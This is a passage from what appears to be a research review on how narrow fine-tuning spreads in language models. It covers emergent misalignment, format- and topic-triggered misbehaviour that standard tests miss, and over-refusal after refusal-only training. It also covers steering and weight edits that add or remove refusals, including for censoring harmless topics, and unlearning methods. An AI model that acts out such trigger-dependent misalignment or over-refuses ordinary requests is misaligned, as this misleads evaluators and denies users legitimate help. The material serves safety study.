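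The difficulty of learning a condition also can't explain why bad medical advice and praise for Nazis belong to the same habit. Soligo and colleagues found that the direction for general misalignment affected the model's predictions of pretraining text more than the direction for narrow misalignment did. The model may therefore already have had a broad concept of bad behaviour that fine-tuning could easily strengthen.

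### How broad is the broad solution?

Even the broad solution doesn't affect all prompts equally. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. The correlation is somewhat inflated because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and used the layer with the best result. But the original models showed almost no such pattern (−0.07).

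Li and colleagues also dispute the claim that different harmful datasets lead to the same internal direction. In one model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, while the average for bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. In both advice datasets, people ask for recommendations. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%, even though the content stayed the same. The apparent general concept of misalignment may therefore partly reflect a shared format.

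### Does the lesson apply to refusal?

None of these experiments trained a model to refuse, but the argument about conditions doesn't depend on which behaviour is trained. It fits the over-refusal that López-Ávila and colleagues found after training only on political refusals. Their remedy combined harmless political questions with a penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour, which is close to what Soligo and colleagues did.

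The numbers may not apply to refusal training. A chat model already refuses some requests and answers others, so training it to refuse a new danger may be able to reuse a detector it already has. Refusing requests about labour strikes would require a new condition, so those refusals might spread more. Emergent misalignment also seems to involve something like a change of character, which a model doesn't need in order to decline more requests. A closer comparison would be to train the same model to refuse one topic with and without the penalty, then measure efficiency and stability in the same way.

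However, *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues) found that training a model to stop refusing in one narrow area, such as cybersecurity, can cause emergent misalignment.

### Learning two tasks in a different order

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) tested refusal directly in two-layer models that copy symbols. Each prompt contains four strings of five symbols with their answers, then a fifth string without one. In one task the answer is the first symbol, as in "kqzbn:k", and in the other it is the last, as in "oebmq:q". The prompt doesn't name the task, so the model has to infer it from the four examples.

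One group of models saw equal numbers of both tasks throughout pretraining. The other started with 90% copy-last prompts, and the share gradually fell to half. All 100 models in this imbalanced group learned both tasks, compared with 22 of the 100 in the balanced group. The researchers continued with only the models that had learned both.

They then trained each model to produce a special refusal token on one of the tasks. In this stage, 90% of the prompts came from the task to be refused and 10% from the task to be kept. The imbalanced models learned the refusal and rarely applied it to the kept task. The balanced models wrongly refused many prompts from the kept task early in fine-tuning but later recovered.

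To find out why, Bruijns and colleagues replaced the second layer's attention output with its average. In the balanced models, this cut accuracy to 52% on copy-first and 43% on copy-last, so both tasks depended on the same component. In the imbalanced models, copy-first fell to 2% while copy-last stayed at 99%. Further tests on the fine-tuned models showed that refusal relied on the components that had mattered most for the original tasks, and where the tasks shared a pathway, the new refusal affected both.

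This matters for repurposing because neither task is dangerous. The imbalanced models could refuse either one selectively, whichever they had learned first. Narrow refusal was possible in this setting because the model processed the two tasks separately. A trainer could exploit the same separation to censor a harmless topic.

The effect may be much weaker in larger models. Across many training settings, two-layer models with more specialised components over-refused less, with a correlation of −0.70. In four-layer models the correlation was −0.21, so specialisation accounted for about 4% of the variation, compared with about half in the two-layer models. Bruijns and colleagues say it isn't yet clear whether the effect is present in models that learn a wide range of tasks. It's also hard to see which order would separate dangerous virology from ordinary virology, since the two draw on much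 the same knowledge.

In a second experiment, the order of the pretraining data mattered. The researchers pretrained small models on sentences that followed or broke a set of invented rules, then fine-tuned them on rule-following sentences only. Models that saw mostly rule-following sentences early in pretraining followed the rules better after fine-tuning than models that saw a constant mixture. Models that saw mostly rule-breaking sentences early did about as badly as models that saw 80% rule-breaking sentences throughout.

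The make-up of the pretraining data, as well as its order, affects how far a lesson spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used another small synthetic setting and varied how often pretraining included the behaviour that fine-tuning would later teach. As the behaviour became more common in pretraining, the spread from one hard task to other tasks rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 of the change in the task itself.

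### Does mixing in harmless data work?

A developer who starts from a finished model can't change its pretraining, but can interleave harmless examples with the fine-tuning data. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared adding harmless examples equal to 5% of the original data with using a KL penalty on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives their results for bad medical advice, each from a single run.

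| Safeguard | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| Random harmless examples | 4.4% | 52.0% |
| Selected harmless examples | 1.5% | 52.4% |

For the last row, the researchers chose answers to which an aligned model assigned much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models did. They left out refusals, which had ranked highly but made the trained model's general answers less coherent.

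The KL penalty did worse here than in Soligo and colleagues' experiment because Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the fine-tuning data itself, so it hindered the learning they wanted. On harmless algebra problems in which the operators had swapped meanings, a model trained with the penalty got at most 1% right, compared with 30% to 38% after ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty did not interfere in this way with training on questions in Faroese. Applying the penalty to other subjects avoids this conflict, but the trainer must decide which subjects to include.

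A penalty can also apply to selected internal features instead of the model's answers. *BLOCK-EM* reports that penalising increases in a fixed set of these features during fine-tuning cut emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six subjects, without harming performance on the target task.

How well interleaving seems to work depends partly on how researchers test it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt asked for the answer inside a Python template, the rate rose to 25%. With the same kind of prompt, the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code.

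The trigger can be a subject as well as a format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Interleaving the two kinds of recipe had made the misbehaviour depend on any mention of the sea rather than on requests for fish recipes.

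*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* examines why studies disagree about interleaving, using Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. No single property of the harmless data explained the disagreement, but much of it came from the standard test questions being short. Lengthening them substantially changed how much misalignment the test found. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a difference in length between the good and bad responses also largely explained why a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once.

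A control in *ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) shows that length doesn't explain everything. They put one sentence before each general question. After training on bad security advice with interleaving, a sentence about changing passwords led to misaligned answers 18.9% of the time, while a matched sentence on an unrelated topic, such as recipe cards, led to them only 1.1% of the time. For legal advice, the figures were 41.9% and 1.7%. For medical advice, the rate with an unrelated sentence was higher, at 11.7%, but still well below the 58.2% with a medical sentence.

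Mai and Kaczér attribute this to a false correlation in the training data. Descriptions of security problems appear only alongside bad answers, because the harmless examples never mention security. The model can therefore learn to respond to the situation instead of the request. To break the link, Mai and Kaczér took descriptions of users' situations from the fine-tuning data and attached them to harmless requests. In one resulting prompt, a user overwhelmed by security alerts asks for the Instagram account of a character from *Frozen*. The request keeps its original good answer.

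The next table shows the share of misaligned answers to general questions when each question came after a sentence about the training subject. Every safeguard added the same amount of data.

| Harmless data added | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Ordinary requests | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half with everyday situations attached | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
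| Half with situations from the training data attached | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

The model still gave bad advice on the training subject more than 90% of the time, so the method narrowed what the model had learned without removing it. Most of the improvement came from everyday situations. The model seems to have needed examples that describe someone's circumstances before an unrelated request, and matching the subject helped further. These results come from one 7-billion-parameter model, and the method covers only the kinds of context in the fine-tuning prompts.

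The refusal triggers that Xue and colleagues describe are correlations of the same kind. For refusals about virology, Mai and Kaczér's remedy would be to add a mention of a virology laboratory to harmless requests, such as one for help with a holiday email, and keep the helpful answers.

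## Can refusal be confined to chosen categories?

The safeguards described so far change the training data or add a penalty during training, and the trainer finds out afterwards how far refusal has spread. Researchers have also built controls meant to make a model refuse a category chosen in advance, such as hate speech or legal advice, and little else.

### A marker for each kind of refusal

The refusal token, introduced in 2024, is a marker at the start of a reply that shows whether the model is refusing. Jain and colleagues trained a Llama 3 (8B) model on five kinds of refusal. In one version, each kind had its own token, and ordinary answers had a different one. The model therefore learned to estimate, before writing anything else, how likely each kind of refusal was to be appropriate.

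An operator can then choose some categories and set a threshold for them. If the most likely refusal marker belongs to a chosen category and its probability exceeds the threshold, the software inserts that marker and the model refuses. Suppose the model gives the answering marker a probability of 0.70 and the marker for incomplete requests 0.20. It would normally answer, but it refuses if the operator has set a threshold of 0.1 for incomplete requests.

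Jain and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.1 to the two kinds of request their models refused least reliably, which were indeterminate requests and requests that treat the model as a person. For comparison, they applied the same threshold to a model with a single marker for all refusals. The table gives refusal rates, with the chosen kinds in the first two rows.

| Kind of request | Category markers, no threshold | Category markers, threshold on two kinds | Single marker, threshold on all refusals |
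|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the model as a person | 85.2% | 90.1% | 93.8% |
| Indeterminate | 85.6% | 93.6% | 88.5% |
| Incomplete | 88.8% | 90.1% | 95.0% |
| Safety | 99.2% | 98.7% | 100.0% |
| Tasks without tools | 85.4% | 89.2% | 94.8% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 11.6% | 11.9% | 22.8% |

With category markers, refusals of the two chosen kinds of request rose by 5 and 8 points, while refusals of harmless look-alikes hardly changed. The single marker raised refusals of the look-alikes from 13.3% to 22.8%. The 379 look-alikes are a demanding test because they closely resemble requests the model should decline. But a model trained without any of these refusals declined only 1.3% of them, so the training introduced some over-refusal that the thresholds did not remove.

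Switching off the marker for one kind of refusal usually reduced refusals of that kind without affecting the others, but a marker can't separate categories that overlap in the data. The exception was requests that treat the model as a person. Many of these asked for things like stock tips, which the model could also decline as unsafe or as needing live data, so it used another marker and still refused.

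In another experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a model to refuse harmless questions about events after its training data ended. When they used about 2,000 such refusals and no similar questions it should answer, the model's refusal rate on ordinary trivia questions rose from about 0% to 15%. Adding one answerable question about an earlier event for each refusal prevented this increase, much as boundary pairs did for political persuasion.

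Only one of the five categories concerns danger, and the markers worked for most of the others too. According to Khindkar and Povarova, Alagharu and colleagues (2026) later found that fine-tuning with category markers also produces separable directions inside the model, and used them to control several kinds of refusal.

### A refusal direction with a condition

Refusal tokens require a round of fine-tuning. Steering doesn't, but adding a refusal direction to every request makes a model refuse almost everything, as Joad and colleagues found with nearly all of their 11 directions. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, solved this by adding the direction only when the prompt meets a condition. Their method, CAST, changes an activation *h* to

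*h*′ = *h* + *f*(sim(*h*, proj(*h*))) · *α* · *v*

Here *v* is the refusal direction and *α* sets its strength. A second vector, the condition direction *c*, represents a category of prompt, and proj(*h*) is the part of *h* that lies along *c*. The function sim is cosine similarity, and *f* is 1 if the similarity is above a threshold *θ* and 0 otherwise. When *f* is 0, the model runs unmodified. The software checks the condition once, while the model reads the prompt. If the prompt meets the condition, the software adds *v* at every later step of the reply.

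A search picks the layer and cut-off that best separate the training prompts, and sometimes the prompts in the category fall below the cut-off. For the Hermes 2 Pro model, a prompt counted as harmful when its similarity at layer 7 was under 0.048. The condition direction is therefore a fitted classifier, and a high similarity does not always mean that a prompt belongs to the category.

Lee and colleagues computed *v* without using any dangerous requests. They paired 100 ordinary instructions, such as one to explain dark matter, with 100 response openings that refuse and 100 that comply. The direction *v* captures the main difference in activations between the two sets of openings. Both sets use the same instructions, whereas Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones. Adding *v* still makes models refuse, which is good evidence for a general switch, although phrases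 like "Sorry I can't" may be associated with danger because they often follow dangerous requests in training. With *v* added unconditionally, a small Qwen model declined to name two countries that use the euro, referring to its capabilities.

For the condition, they compared 4,050 harmful prompts from 45 categories with ordinary instructions. They then tested seven models on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new ordinary ones. The table shows four of the models. Each cell gives the share of harmful prompts refused, then the share of ordinary ones.

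| Model | No steering | Refusal direction on every prompt | Refusal direction with condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 (1.8B) | 45.8% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 96.4% | 90.7% / 2.2% |
| Hermes 2 Pro (8B) | 19.3% / 1.0% | 98.0% / 91.8% | 83.3% / 2.4% |
| Zephyr (7B) | 35.8% / 0.2% | 99.3% / 94.8% | 88.2% / 6.8% |
| NeuralDaredevil (8B) | 25.8% / 2.4% | 99.1% / 98.6% | 83.3% / 3.0% |

The last model is a Llama 3 derivative whose maker had removed most of its tendency to refuse, using a method based on Arditi and colleagues' work. The condition still worked, so the model could evidently still tell harmful prompts from ordinary ones. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

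Lee and colleagues next built conditions for five narrower categories: crime planning, hate speech, sexual content, legal opinions and health consultations. They had GPT-4o make the prompts by rewriting 1,200 ordinary instructions to touch on each category. For crime planning, an instruction to write three adjectives describing a day became a request for three actions for a heist. For legal opinions, it became a request for three aspects of copyright law, and for health consultations, three factors that affect digestion.

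The legal and health conditions detect subjects, so a model that uses them to refuse is already turning down harmless requests, such as one for a list of three aspects of copyright law. Lee and colleagues justify such rules on the grounds that medical advice might be unwelcome in one product and essential in another.

An operator can join conditions with "or", so that the model refuses both hate speech and legal opinions, for example. An operator can also reverse a condition, so that the model refuses everything outside one category. A reversed condition also blocked subjects absent from its training data, including gambling and malware. It worked better when the permitted category was hate speech than when it was legal opinions, because hate speech differs more in meaning from the other categories.

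The thresholds may not transfer easily to other models. *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) used CAST as a baseline. On Llama 3.1 (8B), the crime condition led the model to refuse 81.8% of crime prompts and 1.8% of ordinary ones. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the figures were 65.4% and 48.6%, the same as with unconditional steering, so the condition seems to have triggered on every prompt. On the 3-billion-parameter version, the condition for sexual content rarely triggered, and the model refused only 9.8% of those prompts.

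### Editing the weights for one category

CAST needs extra software whenever the model runs. Kasliwal and colleagues' method, C-Δθ, instead changes the model's weights, so the edited model runs like any other. The name stands for a change in weights (Δθ) restricted to a circuit (C), a small part of the network that a behaviour depends on.

To find the circuit, the researchers run the model on each prompt in the category twice, once with a refusal opening attached and once with a compliant one. They then estimate how much each output channel of the model's MLPs contributes to the difference in what the model predicts next. They keep the highest-scoring 15% or 20% of these channels, which hold less than 5% of the model's weights.

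The next step is to train two copies of the model on the category's prompts, one to begin with a refusal and the other to begin by complying. Only the weights in the circuit may change. Subtracting one copy from the other gives the edit, which the researchers add to the original model:

Δθ = θ(refusing copy) − θ(complying copy)

θ′ = θ(original) + *α* Δθ

The subtraction cancels out changes that both copies share, such as those from seeing the same prompts. The researchers then chose the strength *α* for each model and category to get as many refusals as possible while keeping refusals of ordinary prompts under 10%, or 15% for health and legal prompts.

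The study used Lee and colleagues' five categories, with 700 training prompts and 500 test prompts from each. The table shows results for two of the six models.

| Category | Llama 3.1 (8B): category refused, before and after | Llama 3.1 (8B): ordinary prompts refused after | Gemma 3 (4B): category refused, before and after | Gemma 3 (4B): ordinary prompts refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 42.2%, 83.6% | 2.6% | 34.8%, 90.8% | 2.8% |
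| Hate speech | 61.8%, 83.6% | 1.0% | 64.6%, 91.0% | 1.2% |
| Sexual content | 8.4%, 63.8% | 7.2% | 8.0%, 74.2% | 3.2% |
| Health | 12.2%, 51.4% | 10.8% | 4.6%, 52.2% | 9.6% |
| Legal | 4.4%, 42.6% | 6.2% | 1.0%, 36.8% | 11.2% |

Refusal rates for health and legal prompts stayed well below those for crime. Kasliwal and colleagues attribute this to the original models, which already separate crime and hate speech from ordinary requests. But on Llama, the edits raised refusal rates by similar amounts, 38 percentage points for legal prompts and 41 for crime. Refusal rates for the harmless subjects started much lower, and the edits for those subjects also caused more refusals of ordinary prompts.

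The edits also raised refusals outside their chosen categories. On SORRY-Bench, a separate set of requests that models should arguably decline, the crime edit raised Llama's refusals of health prompts from 50% to 90%. The health edit raised them to 80%, a difference of one prompt in a group of ten. On Gemma, the crime edit raised refusals in a group of legal prompts from 30% to 95%, while the legal edit raised them to 75%. Kasliwal and colleagues read this spread as a sign that refusals in different categories depend on a shared part of the network.

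The circuits for different categories overlap heavily. On Llama, the average overlap between two categories' circuits was 0.571 (the channels they share divided by all the channels in either). Since the circuits are equal in size, two circuits share about 73% of their channels on average, compared with 20% if channels were selected at random. Some of this overlap may come from the method, because the researchers attached the same refusing and complying openings in every category.

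Kasliwal and colleagues tested whether the choice of channels matters by editing the lowest-scoring ones instead. On Llama, refusal rates for the target category were about 20 percentage points lower on average than in the main results. On Gemma, they stayed close to the main results, at 79.8% for crime and 87.0% for hate speech. Editing all the MLP output weights, without selecting a circuit, was much less selective for crime on Llama, where the model refused 15.4% of ordinary prompts. It was more selective for sexual content, where the model refused 3.8% of ordinary prompts, compared with 7.2% when only the circuit was edited. The circuit helped in some cases, but the evidence that each category has its own circuit is weak.

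### What happens with refusals alone

One baseline was ordinary fine-tuning on about 700 prompts from a single category, each paired with a refusal, with no harmless examples and no complying copy to subtract. Across six models and five categories, the trained models refused 93% to 100% of the category's prompts. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 also refused at least 92% of ordinary prompts, whichever category they were trained on. This spread was more extreme than the one López-Ávila and colleagues saw after training only on political refusals, because the ordinary prompts were everyday instructions with no alarming wording.

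Gemma 3 (4B) refused fewer ordinary prompts, so differences between the categories are visible. The table gives the share of these prompts it refused after learning from each category. For the middle column, the researchers used the same subtraction as in C-Δθ but let training change weights throughout the model.

| Category | Refusals only | Subtraction, no circuit | C-Δθ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 18.6% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
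| Crime | 57.0% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| Sexual content | 68.6% | 32.2% | 3.2% |
| Health | 83.4% | 40.2% | 9.6% |
| Legal | 90.8% | 34.4% | 11.2% |

Refusal spread least from hate speech prompts and most from health and legal prompts, many of which were harmless, such as a request for three terms that define a court verdict. This pattern would follow from the argument about conditions if the model could already detect hate speech but had to learn a new rule for court verdicts.

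Refusal of hate speech may also be easier to confine because hate speech is so unlike ordinary requests, rather than because it is dangerous, as Lee and colleagues' results suggest. Training a model to refuse prompts about a harmless but distinctive subject, such as beekeeping, would help separate the two explanations. If danger keeps refusal narrow, refusals about beekeeping should spread as widely as those about court verdicts. The ranking also comes from a single training run per category.

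The last column looks best partly because the researchers tuned the strength of C-Δθ to limit refusals of ordinary prompts. The refusal-only model had no such setting. Still, a developer who tested that model only on prompts it was meant to refuse would have given it a nearly perfect score.

### Political refusals in both directions

In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) worked with Qwen models that decline many questions about Chinese politics. They aimed to remove those refusals without making the models more willing to help with fraud or violence.

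They first had to decide what counts as a refusal, because the models often give an official line or change the subject instead of declining. They had each model answer every prompt five times and used another model to judge whether each answer was a refusal. They then weighted the verdicts by each answer's probability to get a score from −1 (compliance) to 1 (refusal).

Khindkar and Povarova's results show why this is necessary. After they switched off the features for questions about the model itself, a classifier based on wording measured a sharp fall in refusals. But a judge model classed half the replies as deflections and 40% as outright refusals, so the model had mostly changed how it declined.

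García-Ferrero and colleagues computed a direction at each layer from prompts the model refused and prompts it answered. Before scaling to length 1, their basic formula is

*v* = (Σ + *λI*)⁻¹ (*μ*(refused) − *μ*(answered))

where each *μ* is an average activation. The matrix Σ records how activations vary among the answered prompts, *I* is the identity matrix and *λ* is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. With *λI* alone, the formula would give the plain difference in averages. Including Σ reduces the weight of patterns that already vary a lot among ordinary prompts and are therefore less likely to be about refusal. The best version also gives more weight to clear refusals and clear answers. It used 1,497 politically sensitive prompts and 3,712 others, including mathematics, code and casual conversation.

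A political test with 340 prompts about China and a safety test with 100 harmful requests measured the effects of subtracting a small amount of this direction at several layers.

| Model | Political prompts refused, before and after | Harmful requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next (80B) | 92.4%, 23.8% | 99%, 99% |
| Qwen, 4B, with written reasoning | 81.5%, 34.7% | 98%, 78% |
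| Qwen, 4B, without written reasoning | 89.1%, 32.7% | 99%, 55% |

The researchers regard 23.8% as full removal because some of the political prompts could count as incitement. On the largest model, the method removed political refusals and left safety refusals intact, which would not be possible if a single switch controlled all refusals. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that larger models represent different kinds of refusal separately, while smaller models merge them. Joad and colleagues made a similar guess about very large models.

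The 99% comes from the best of eight combinations of formula and training data on the 80-billion-parameter model. With the other seven, refusals of harmful requests fell to between 81% and 92%, even though some removed fewer political refusals. The best combination also cut accuracy on a set of engineering questions from 77% to 68%. So steering can reduce a large model's political refusals while preserving its refusals of harmful requests, but only with a carefully estimated direction.

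Adding the same direction, instead of subtracting it, causes refusals. García-Ferrero and colleagues tested this on questions about politics around the world, such as whether Britain's National Health Service is collapsing, and on 100 random prompts from general conversations. The model normally refused 25% of the political questions. Adding the direction weakly raised this to nearly 50% with little effect on the general prompts, and adding it more strongly raised it to 72% with a modest increase in general refusals. When the researchers increased the strength further to bring political refusals towards 100%, the model also refused most general prompts and became largely unusable.

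This pattern could arise even if the direction isn't specific to politics. With no condition, the method pushes every prompt towards refusal, and the model first refuses those that were already close to being refused. It refused a quarter of the political questions before any steering, so many of the others may have been close too. If so, the 72% setting should also have made the model refuse questions about medicine or religion that it normally answers with some hesitation. Random conversation prompts would include few such questions. García-Ferrero and colleagues acknowledge that a robust version would need carefully chosen data or a condition like CAST's.

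### How the methods compare

| Method | Where the category is defined | Data | Spread beyond the category | Harmless prompts inside or near the category tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal tokens | Labels on the training refusals; thresholds set afterwards | About 10,000 labelled refusals and 1,000 harmless look-alikes | Other kinds of refusal changed by less than 4 points | Yes, 379 look-alikes; about 12% refused |
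| CAST | Prompts used to compute the condition direction | 700 prompts from the category and 3,500 from others; no training | 2% to 7% of ordinary prompts refused under a general harm condition | No |
| C-Δθ | Prompts used to find the circuit and train the two copies | 700 prompts from the category, with refusing and complying openings | 1% to 11% of ordinary prompts refused on two models; large spread to other harm categories | No |
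| Refusal Steering | Prompts used to compute the refusal direction | 1,497 political prompts and 3,712 others | Modest at 72% political refusal; most general prompts refused near 100% | No boundary within politics tested |

The figures in the fourth column come from different tests, so they don't rank the methods. The last column shows a larger gap. A test on ordinary instructions can show that a model refuses health questions but still answers unrelated requests, such as describing a day in three adjectives. It can't show whether the model can tell a dangerous health question from a safe one. Kasliwal and colleagues say the harmless prompts in their data match the harmful ones in topic. However, their printed example pairs a prompt about plotting a heist with the request to describe a day, which matches it in form and length but has nothing to do with crime.

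### The category is an input

In all four methods, whoever supplies the labels or prompts chooses the category, and there is no check on whether it is dangerous. To make a model refuse questions about labour strikes, an operator using CAST would replace the 700 prompts about heists with 700 about strikes and run the same search. Lee and colleagues say most of their experiments take less than an hour to repeat.

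More precise methods make this kind of repurposing more practical. An operator who suppresses a topic by steering every prompt also makes the model refuse ordinary requests, so users will notice and may leave. Under CAST's general harm condition, Hermes 2 Pro refused only 14 more ordinary prompts per thousand than it did without steering. If a condition for strikes worked as well, people who never asked about strikes would hardly notice it. The same precision helps a developer block requests about pathogen enhancement without annoying other users.

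However, censorship and hazard-specific refusal need different kinds of precision. A censor who wants a model to avoid strikes altogether only needs to separate that subject from others, which CAST and C-Δθ were built and tested to do. Hazard-specific refusal requires separating dangerous virology requests from harmless ones, and of these methods, only refusal tokens were tested on harmless requests close to the boundary. But the harmless topics tried so far were harder to suppress cleanly than crime or hate speech, so a censor would currently get a leakier result than a safety team.

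Kasliwal and colleagues plan to release their training code and the edited models, but to vet anyone who asks for the separate edits and circuit maps. They worry that subtracting an edit, instead of adding it, would remove a model's refusals. The restriction does little to prevent people from making models refuse other subjects, since anyone with the code and a few hundred prompts on another subject could compute a new edit.

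## Is removing dangerous knowledge more specific than refusing to share it?

The methods described so far leave a model's knowledge in place and change only whether the model shares it. Unlearning tries to change a trained model so that it can no longer use the knowledge. A model that has lost the knowledge doesn't need to judge anyone's intent. In Yuan and colleagues' test, o3 could not have supplied the firework details if it had unlearned them, however innocent the request sounded.

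However, a model can stop producing something without forgetting it. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports an experiment on Gemma 3, one of Google's open models. Switching off a single feature for French stopped the model from writing French, but it still understood the language, and its general reasoning did not get worse.

### Scrambling a subject

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the method that later work most often uses for comparison. It also introduced WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score about 25%.

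RMU needs a forget set, which contains texts whose knowledge the model should lose, and a retain set, whose knowledge it should keep. For biosecurity, the forget set was a collection of research papers on the subjects of the questions, and the retain set was text from Wikipedia. Dang, Pham and colleagues, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write the training loss as

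*L* = average of ‖*h*(*x*ꜰ) − *cu*‖² + *α* × average of ‖*h*(*x*ʀ) − *h*₀(*x*ʀ)‖²

The first term is computed on texts *x*ꜰ from the forget set. It shrinks as *h*, the model's activation at one chosen layer, approaches a meaningless target *cu*, where *u* is a random direction fixed before training and *c* sets the target's size. The second term is computed on texts *x*ʀ from the retain set. It grows as *h* moves away from *h*₀, the original model's activation, and *α* sets this term's weight.

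Suppose an activation had only two numbers and *cu* were (6, 8). A virology passage with the activation (1, 2) would add (1 − 6)² + (2 − 8)² = 61 to the first term, and training would push the activation towards (6, 8). A Wikipedia passage whose activation had drifted from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1) would add 0.01 to the second term, which becomes 10 when multiplied by an *α* of 1,000.

On standard tests, RMU looks precise. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) applied it to Zephyr, an open 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions fell from 63.7% to 28.6%, close to guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 56.5%.

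In an RMU model, activations on a hazardous prompt are similar to the original model's until the layer that the training targeted, where they become much larger. The later layers receive a strong but meaningless signal, and the model typically writes gibberish. Dang and colleagues show mathematically, under simplifying assumptions, why a random target should make the scores for possible next tokens more random. On WMDP questions, the highest score was typically lower in an RMU model than in the original.

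This disruption accounts for much of the lost accuracy, but not all of it. RMU therefore works largely like a switch triggered by topic. The model still has to detect a hazardous subject, and it then produces noise where a refusal-trained model would refuse.

The noise doesn't have to be related to the hazard. CUT, an early version of the method, instead pushed activations along the difference between a prompt telling the model it was a novice at a subject such as bioterrorism and one telling it that it was an expert. CUT reduced Zephyr's biosecurity score from 65.5% to 29.3% and its MMLU score from 58.5% to 57.0%. The test settings differed slightly from Ling and colleagues', but a random direction seems to have worked about as well as CUT's.

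*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaces RMU's random target with a direction that represents truth. The resulting models forgot the hazardous material and also scored higher on a truthfulness test. So the only part of RMU that is specific to danger is the choice of texts for the forget set.

### A question about blood cells

Li, Pan and colleagues found that the unlearning method CUT largely preserved accuracy on college biology and college computer science but greatly reduced it on introductory virology and computer security. CUT worked better with unrelated text as its retain set than with the harmless biology and computing text they had prepared, which might have protected those subjects. A retain set that resembled the forget set taught the model some of the knowledge it was supposed to lose.

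Ling and colleagues also tested harmless questions that, unlike MMLU's virology questions, aren't about the subject the model was trained to forget and only appear near a mention of it. In one example, a note before the question says that the prompt comes from a biosecurity review and requires no operational instructions. The question is "Which blood cells carry oxygen in the human body?" The original model answers that red blood cells do, while the RMU model starts a sentence about a group of people involved in accidents in 2019.

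To measure this kind of damage, the researchers placed a WMDP question and its answer before an ordinary MMLU question, then scored only the answer to the MMLU question. One pair combined a question about how to tell natural epidemics from biological attacks with an abstract algebra problem. In another test, they replaced one wrong option in an MMLU question with a hazardous term, such as the name of a virus. The table includes results for their own method, RA², which is meant to limit the damage.

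| Model | WMDP biosecurity | MMLU | MMLU after a WMDP question | MMLU with a hazardous option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr (7B), original | 63.7% | 58.1% | 55.9% | 61.1% |
| Zephyr with RMU | 28.6% | 56.5% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Zephyr with RA² | 29.8% | 56.6% | 42.2% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3 (8B), original | 76.2% | 72.9% | 73.0% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3 with RMU | 36.3% | 57.3% | 44.5% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3 with RA² | 31.0% | 66.6% | 50.6% | 66.0% |

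After a WMDP question, the RMU version of Zephyr did little better than guessing on subjects it could handle well enough before the question. The model retained its knowledge of algebra, but the hazardous subject had set off a disruption that affected everything that followed. Ling and colleagues compare this with the trigger-like behaviour that *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) emphasizes.

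RA² stands for Retain-Anchored Attraction. It gives activations on the forget set a more useful place to go than a random point. First, the method collects 5,000 reference activations, called anchors, from ordinary text. Then it pulls each activation *h* from the forget set towards the few anchors closest to it by reducing

Σ *w*ⱼ (1 − cos(*h*, *r*ⱼ))

where each *r*ⱼ is a nearby anchor and the weights *w*ⱼ are larger for closer ones. A second term, much like RMU's, keeps activations on the retain set where they were. The later layers therefore receive something that resembles ordinary text, and the RA² model answers the question about blood cells correctly, though with some misspellings.

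The researchers also ran the method in reverse, pushing activations away from the anchors. On Zephyr, the reversed version removed biosecurity knowledge about as well as the normal one (29.5% compared with 29.3%) and scored slightly higher on MMLU. But on MMLU questions that followed a WMDP question, it scored 24.0%, compared with 43.0% for the normal version. Two models can therefore look equally precise on the usual tests but perform very differently on harmless questions in a sensitive context.

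RA² still reduced Zephyr's accuracy by about a quarter in that setting, and Qwen's by nearly a third. It also did slightly worse than RMU at removing cybersecurity knowledge. The tests cover short multiple-choice questions. The damage could be larger or smaller in a longer conversation, such as a vaccine researcher discussing viruses with a model for an hour.

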